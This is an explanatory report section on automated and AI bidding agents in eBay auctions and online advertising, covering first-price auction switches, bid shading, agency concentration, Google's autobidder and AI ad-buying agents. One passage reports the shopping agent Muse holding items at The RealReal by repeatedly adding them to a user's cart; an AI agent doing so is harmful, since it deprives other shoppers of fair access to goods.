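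eBay also earns significant advertising revenue from Promoted Listings, which sellers pay for to make their items more visible. An outside agent that reads listings on a shopper's behalf may pay no attention to them, which gives eBay a reason to prefer agents it controls. It launched its own shopping agent in May 2025. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), eBay's chief executive, Jamie Iannone, said that his first priority had been to build such tools in-house. He also described the traffic that AI sends to eBay as "very small", so turning some of it away has probably cost the company little so far. None of this proves that eBay's stated reasons are false. A company can want safe transactions and advertising income at the same time.

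Agents can harm people who shop by hand. According to Apetrei, the technology site The Verge found in October 2026 that Muse could hold items on The RealReal, a secondhand designer store, by repeatedly adding them to a user's cart. The RealReal then updated its bot system. Rules against automated carts protect other shoppers from having items held this way.

In the two cases reported from eBay, by contrast, neither agent bid against anybody. The Muse user who lost access had been getting a daily digest of watches for sale, with prices and links. In the other case, Gazetteer SF reports, software engineer Alex Wennerberg let the AI assistant Instinct post more than 20 listings, and eBay took this for a hacked account, removed the listings and locked him out. Blocking the digest doesn't protect manual bidders from late bids, though they may face one fewer rival for a watch the user would otherwise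 have found. The seller of that watch loses a possible bidder, and the price depends on how many serious bidders turn up.

Sniping services have logged in to users' accounts to place bids for them since at least 2000. The ban on "automated means" seems to cover these services, but Backus and colleagues describe them as widely available, and as late as 2014 a buying guide on eBay's site called sniping the best-kept secret on eBay. Whether the newer wording covers them depends on what counts as human review, since the user approves a maximum bid days in advance but is absent when the bid is placed. If eBay required a person to confirm each bid as it was placed, an agent could still search, compare and suggest a maximum, but it could no longer bid while its user was asleep. This would protect incremental bidders from bots and make bidding less convenient for people who use them.

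## Records from advertising auctions, where automated bidding is the norm

eBay's bidders can choose whether to use an agent. Buyers of display ads, the banners and boxes on web pages, mostly cannot. When a page loads, an ad exchange collects bids for the space, picks a winner and shows the ad within milliseconds, so nobody could bid by hand. Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, describe the usual arrangement. Advertisers set the terms of a campaign, and a demand-side platform, a company whose software bids for many clients, places the bids. These auctions are the closest real case of full adoption, although some agents are better than others.

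Advertisers on a search engine can still set their own bids, for example one price for each group of keywords, or leave them to an autobidder. Aggarwal and colleagues describe adoption of autobidders as strong. The often-quoted figure that autobidders place 80% of spending dates from 2020, so it is too old to show how many advertisers still set their own bids. eMarketer's *Programmatic Advertising Forecast and Trends H1 2026* forecasts that programmatic buying, meaning purchases through software, will pass $200 billion this year, but that total includes campaigns in which a human trader decides what to bid, so it doesn't give the autobidders' share either.

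### The switch to first-price auctions

Display exchanges traditionally used second-price auctions. Web publishers often saw a large gap between the top two bids, sometimes as much as 70%, and to capture some of it they began using software that adjusted the minimum price from one auction to the next. Advertisers suspected some sellers of setting the minimum after seeing the bids, which would let a seller charge the winner almost its full bid. Under a first-price rule the winner already pays its own bid, so a seller can't raise the price this way.

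The switch to first-price auctions tested how quickly agents could learn to bid below their users' values, because an agent that kept bidding its user's full value would now pay that amount whenever it won.

Goke and colleagues studied daily sales on the exchange Xandr, where four groups of publishers switched at different times. They compared each group with publishers that had not yet switched. The simpler method subtracts the other publishers' price change from the switchers' price change. The stricter method gives more weight to publishers whose earlier prices had moved similarly to the switchers'.

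| Date of switch | Publishers that switched | Price rise the next day, simple comparison | Price rise in the first week, stricter comparison | Return to the old price, stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | not within ten weeks |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | about ten weeks |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | about fifteen weeks |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | not significant | no significant rise |

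Goke and colleagues conclude that some agents shaded their bids too little at first and improved later. If every agent had adjusted at once, prices would have gone straight to a new level and stayed there. The timing is less certain than the initial jump, because in some versions of their analysis prices rise again after ten weeks or don't quite return to the old level.

Publishers did not always earn more when prices rose. The 44 that switched in September 2019 sold 43% fewer ads in the following month, and their combined revenue fell from about $14,000 a day to $9,700.

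### Which agents adjusted, and how fast

Xandr also supplied its own bidding agent. Advertisers who used it paid 39% more the day after the September 2017 switch than before it, but the increase was no longer significant after six days. Other advertisers paid 84% more that day, and their prices were still higher after 60 days. Xandr had coordinated the switch, so it was well placed to prepare its agent. Bidder size was a less reliable indicator of skill, since the largest bidders' prices rose more than those of medium-sized bidders.

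In April 2020, by contrast, users of Xandr's agent paid 68% more and other advertisers 41% more. But the agent had cut its purchases from those publishers by 80%. Goke and colleagues suggest that it kept buying only the ads its users valued most, which would raise the average price.

Prices can also fall because advertisers take their money elsewhere, so prices alone do not show whether a particular agent has learned to shade. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, examined individual bids on a platform that switched all its auctions at once in early 2019. On one large American website, prices and revenue returned to normal after about five weeks. They then followed 11 ads that four major bidders had been trying to place there, using 19 million bids made between one month before the switch and three months after it.

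Under the second-price rule, the study could take each bid as the value of the ad space to the bidder. For each later bid, when winners paid what they bid, it used rival bids in similar auctions a few hours apart to work out the lowest value that would justify the bid. Suppose a bid of $1.00 wins 30% of the time and a bid of $0.80 would win 20%. An advertiser who values the space at $1.10 earns an average of $0.03 an auction with the higher bid and $0.06 with the lower one. The higher bid earns more only if the advertiser values the space at more than $1.40.

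By this measure, the agents bid as if the switch had raised the value of the space by about 30%. Their bids fell by only about 5% on average, and the prices they paid were about 35% higher. Three months later, agents were still bidding too much for about three-quarters of the ads, and the average had not improved.

No bidder was consistently better than the others. One bidder cut its bids for one ad by about 30% and paid slightly less than before the switch, but raised its bids for another ad by 24% in the first month and paid 65% more. Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that bidders may not have monitored their long-running ads closely enough. Their analysis excludes one large bidder with corporate ties to the platform, which may be why they found no counterpart to Xandr's quick agent.

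The 11 ads ran longer than most, so they are not typical. The method also assumes that the space was worth about the same before and after the switch. With a more cautious estimate of the earlier value, seven of the 11 still show overbidding in most weeks. Other bidders, or newer ads from the same bidders, may have brought the market price down while these ads lagged. An advertiser can therefore go on overpaying for months after average prices look normal.

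Trade reports also describe an early rise in prices and a later decline, though many of the people quoted sell bidding tools or services. In Digiday's *'It's going to be a big change for us'*, Jay Friedman, president of the ad agency Goodway Group, said the first wave of switches in 2017 raised prices by 15% to 20% in some cases, but that his agency's algorithms had protected its clients. eMarketer's *First-Price Auctions Are Driving Up Ad Prices* (2018) describes a test in which prices stayed 54% above those in second-price auctions, apparently even with bid shading.

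Google finished switching its exchange to first-price auctions in September 2019, by which time bid-shading tools had spread. In *Facing The Cruel Reality Of First-Price Auctions*, a column from the sellers' side, Wang complains that publishers expected a price jump and got the opposite. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* notes that some exchanges reported significant revenue losses after switching. Agents that maximize return on investment would have this effect, since they shade their bids more than agents that maximize profit.

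Advertisers with slower agents lost money, as the uneven-adoption claim predicts, but mainly to publishers. A better agent kept its user from overpaying but gained nothing from rivals' mistakes, and could even lose ad space to rivals that bid too much. The overpayment disappeared from average prices within about five to fifteen weeks, except after the 2017 switch, when prices were still high at the end of the comparison.

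### Rival advertisers with the same agent

Overbidding declines as agents improve, but prices can fall below the competitive level when rivals hire the same firm to bid for them. On a search results page, an advertiser pays for each click roughly what the advertiser just below it bid. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks a day and the second brings 50. Three florists bid $5, $4 and $2 a click. The first florist pays $400 a day and the second pays $100, so the search engine earns $500.

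If one agency bids for the first two florists, it can lower the second florist's bid from $4 to $2.01, and both keep their positions. The second still pays $100, the first pays $201 and the search engine earns $301. Neither florist gives up anything, whereas B had to wait a day for a camera in the earlier example of a sniping service that rotated its users' bids.

Advertisers on Google increasingly bid through a handful of specialized intermediaries. In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021) measured how much this concentration costs Google, using data on nearly 40 million of its keyword auctions. They sorted the keywords into themes by computer and treated each theme as a market.

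Simply comparing concentrated and less concentrated markets could mislead, because a boom in some product might attract both higher bids and more agencies. The study therefore used mergers and acquisitions among the intermediaries. A merger between two agencies raises concentration in markets where both have clients and leaves other markets unchanged. If agencies merge for reasons unrelated to the price of particular keywords, a later difference in revenue between the two sets of markets must come from the merger. The mergers serve as an instrumental variable, like the time zones in the eBay study of newcomers.

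By their estimate, the average rise in concentration linked to such mergers reduced Google's revenue by about 11%. This is strong evidence that automation alone doesn't restore competitive prices, because it comes from actual auctions on the largest search engine. The advertisers all had professional help, and revenue fell because too few firms provided it. Weaker competition needn't explain the whole drop, though, since a merged agency can also pool its clients' data and improve its bidding. The estimate also covers only Google's loss, and the agencies may have kept part of the saving instead of passing it on to advertisers.

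According to the American Economic Association, the researchers caution that their estimate ignores how platforms might respond. A platform could offer bidding tools directly to advertisers, who would no longer need an intermediary. Rivals would no longer share agents, but the seller would run the buyers' agents. Decarolis warned that such integration "could be quite dangerous" because it could help platforms keep their monopoly power.

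### Agents that the seller supplies

Advertisers using Google's autobidder can set a target cost per sale as well as a daily budget. Poulain's *Google's Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem* reports that Google recently made the agent bid more aggressively for campaigns limited by their budgets, which brings the actual cost per sale closer to the target. A campaign with a $10 target that had been getting sales for $5 will move toward $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. Google announced the change in advance and told advertisers what to expect.

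Suppose the campaign has $1,000 a day and spends all of it. At $5 a sale it gets 200 sales, and at $10 it gets 100. In the theory of autobidding, an agent that maximizes sales within a budget and a target cost per sale would buy the cheapest sales, even if that kept its average cost below the target. Moving to $10 would leave this advertiser worse off by the goal it gave the agent.

Poulain argues that Google earns more when advertisers spend more, so an advertiser shouldn't expect a platform's agent to take its side. In this example, however, the campaign pays $1,000 a day either way, so Google would earn more only if the higher bids raised prices for other advertisers or if this advertiser increased its budget to win back the lost sales. Poulain is an executive at Goodway Group, which sells human management of ad campaigns, and the column includes no figures on how costs changed across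 campaigns.

An advertiser can undo the change by entering a target of $5. Advertisers who never look at their targets again will lose the most, so people still differ in skill even when the same company supplies everyone's agent. Results in the used-car experiment also depended heavily on how well people instructed their agents.

Xandr's record shows that a platform's agent can also serve its users well. After the 2017 switch, Xandr's agent protected its users from overpaying sooner than other agents did, even though higher prices would have benefited publishers selling through the exchange. This is possibly because Xandr competed with other demand-side platforms for advertisers. In search advertising, by contrast, Google alone takes 75% to 80% of the revenue, according to Decarolis and Rovigatti.

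### Advertisers who set their own bids

Aggarwal and colleagues, all of whom work at Google, write that autobidding improves advertisers' results because it adjusts bids in real time to the predicted performance of each ad. This is plausible, but Google sells both the ads and the agent. An independent test would randomly assign similar campaigns to manual or automated bidding and compare the advertising cost per sale. The studies of the switch to first-price auctions can't substitute for this test, because software placed all the bids they compared. Decarolis and Rovigatti studied the concentration of intermediaries, not how manual bidders fare.

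An example shows what such a test should look for. Two hotels bid for searches in a second-price auction. Half the searches come from people ready to book, each worth $2.00 to the first hotel and $1.80 to the second. The other half are worth $0.20 each to either hotel. A hotel that sets its own bids can't tell the searches apart, so it bids the average value, which is $1.10 for the first hotel and $1.00 for the second. An autobidder can tell them apart and bids the exact value of each.

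| Who has an autobidder | First hotel's average surplus | Second hotel's average surplus | Search engine's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0.10 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Only the second hotel | $0 | $0.35 | $0.65 |
| Both | $0.10 | $0 | $1.00 |

If only the second hotel has an autobidder, it wins the valuable searches for $1.10 each. The first hotel gets the poor ones, which cost exactly what they are worth. As in the camera auction, the manual bidder loses, the seller loses more, and full adoption returns both to where they started. But the autobidder wins because it knows more about each search, whereas the sniper won by bidding too late for a reply. Entering a true maximum early would have protected A in the camera auction, but it doesn't help the first hotel, which already bids its best estimate of $1.10.

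The example also gives a search engine a reason to offer autobidders to all advertisers instead of selling them to a few, because full adoption recovers the $0.35 it loses while adoption is partial. In a trial that measured only the advertisers who switched, the second hotel's gain of $0.35 would appear as the benefit of automation, although it vanishes once the first hotel has an autobidder too.

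### AI agents that buy ads

Since late 2025, some advertisers have also used AI agents that plan a whole campaign, choose the ad space and move the budget around while the campaign runs. DataBeat, a firm that analyses ad sales, compared these agents with conventional buyers in a report of 22 June 2026, using data on US sales in May across a network with more than $55 million in monthly revenue. PPC Land's *Programmatic buyers gain 13.4% CPM edge over AI agents, DataBeat finds* (2026) gives the main figures.

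| | AI agents | Conventional buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per thousand showings | $6.13 | $6.95 |
| Share of bid opportunities that led to a purchase | 0.204% | 0.183% |
| Auctions entered | 86% fewer | – |

Some later accounts get the price gap slightly wrong. For example, *AI ad-buying agents entered 86% fewer auctions and paid 13.4% less* (Fernandez, 2026) gives the wrong percentage in its title. The $0.82 difference is 13.4% of the agents' price but 11.8% of the conventional buyers' price, so the agents paid 11.8% less.

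Neither group bids by hand. Conventional buyers use algorithms that human traders supervise, so the figures are a comparison of two kinds of software and include no data on manual bidders.

DataBeat attributes the agents' results to careful selection. PPC Land points out that the best ad space usually attracts more bidders and costs more, so low prices and frequent wins could equally mean that the agents bought space few others wanted. The mix of ads could explain the gap by itself. According to PPC Land's *US programmatic CPMs gain 51% year over year, DataBeat finds* (2026), ads in apps averaged $1.70 per thousand showings in the second quarter. If the agents had bought 16% of their ads in apps at that price and paid $6.95 for the rest, their average would have been about $6.11. The $0.82 gap can't be used to measure bidding skill without figures for the same kind of ad or for the sales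 the ads produced.

Publishers lose $0.82 per thousand showings if a conventional buyer would otherwise have paid the average price for the space, and gain $6.13 if it would otherwise have gone unsold.

Sellers of these systems make claims more favourable to agents. The ad-sales company PubMatic and the agency Butler/Till reported that a December 2025 campaign got 40% more showings than comparable conventional buying, but that was one test by companies with an interest in the result.

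There are probably still too few AI agents to move prices across the whole market. In September, Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the ad company Adform, said that neither of the two main protocols for such agents runs at scale (Rijo 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). Programmatic Spain, in *La IA agéntica no tiene que comprar sola*, expects fully autonomous buying to take years and sees a nearer risk to publishers in AI that only decides which ad space receives any bids.

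Suppose three bidders' values for an ad space are drawn independently and evenly from $0 to $100. A second-price auction among them brings in $50 on average. If a filter keeps one of them out, the average falls to $33.33, even though the other two still bid exactly what the space is worth to them. Agents can therefore reduce the seller's revenue even when they bid perfectly, if they enter fewer auctions than the buyers they replace.
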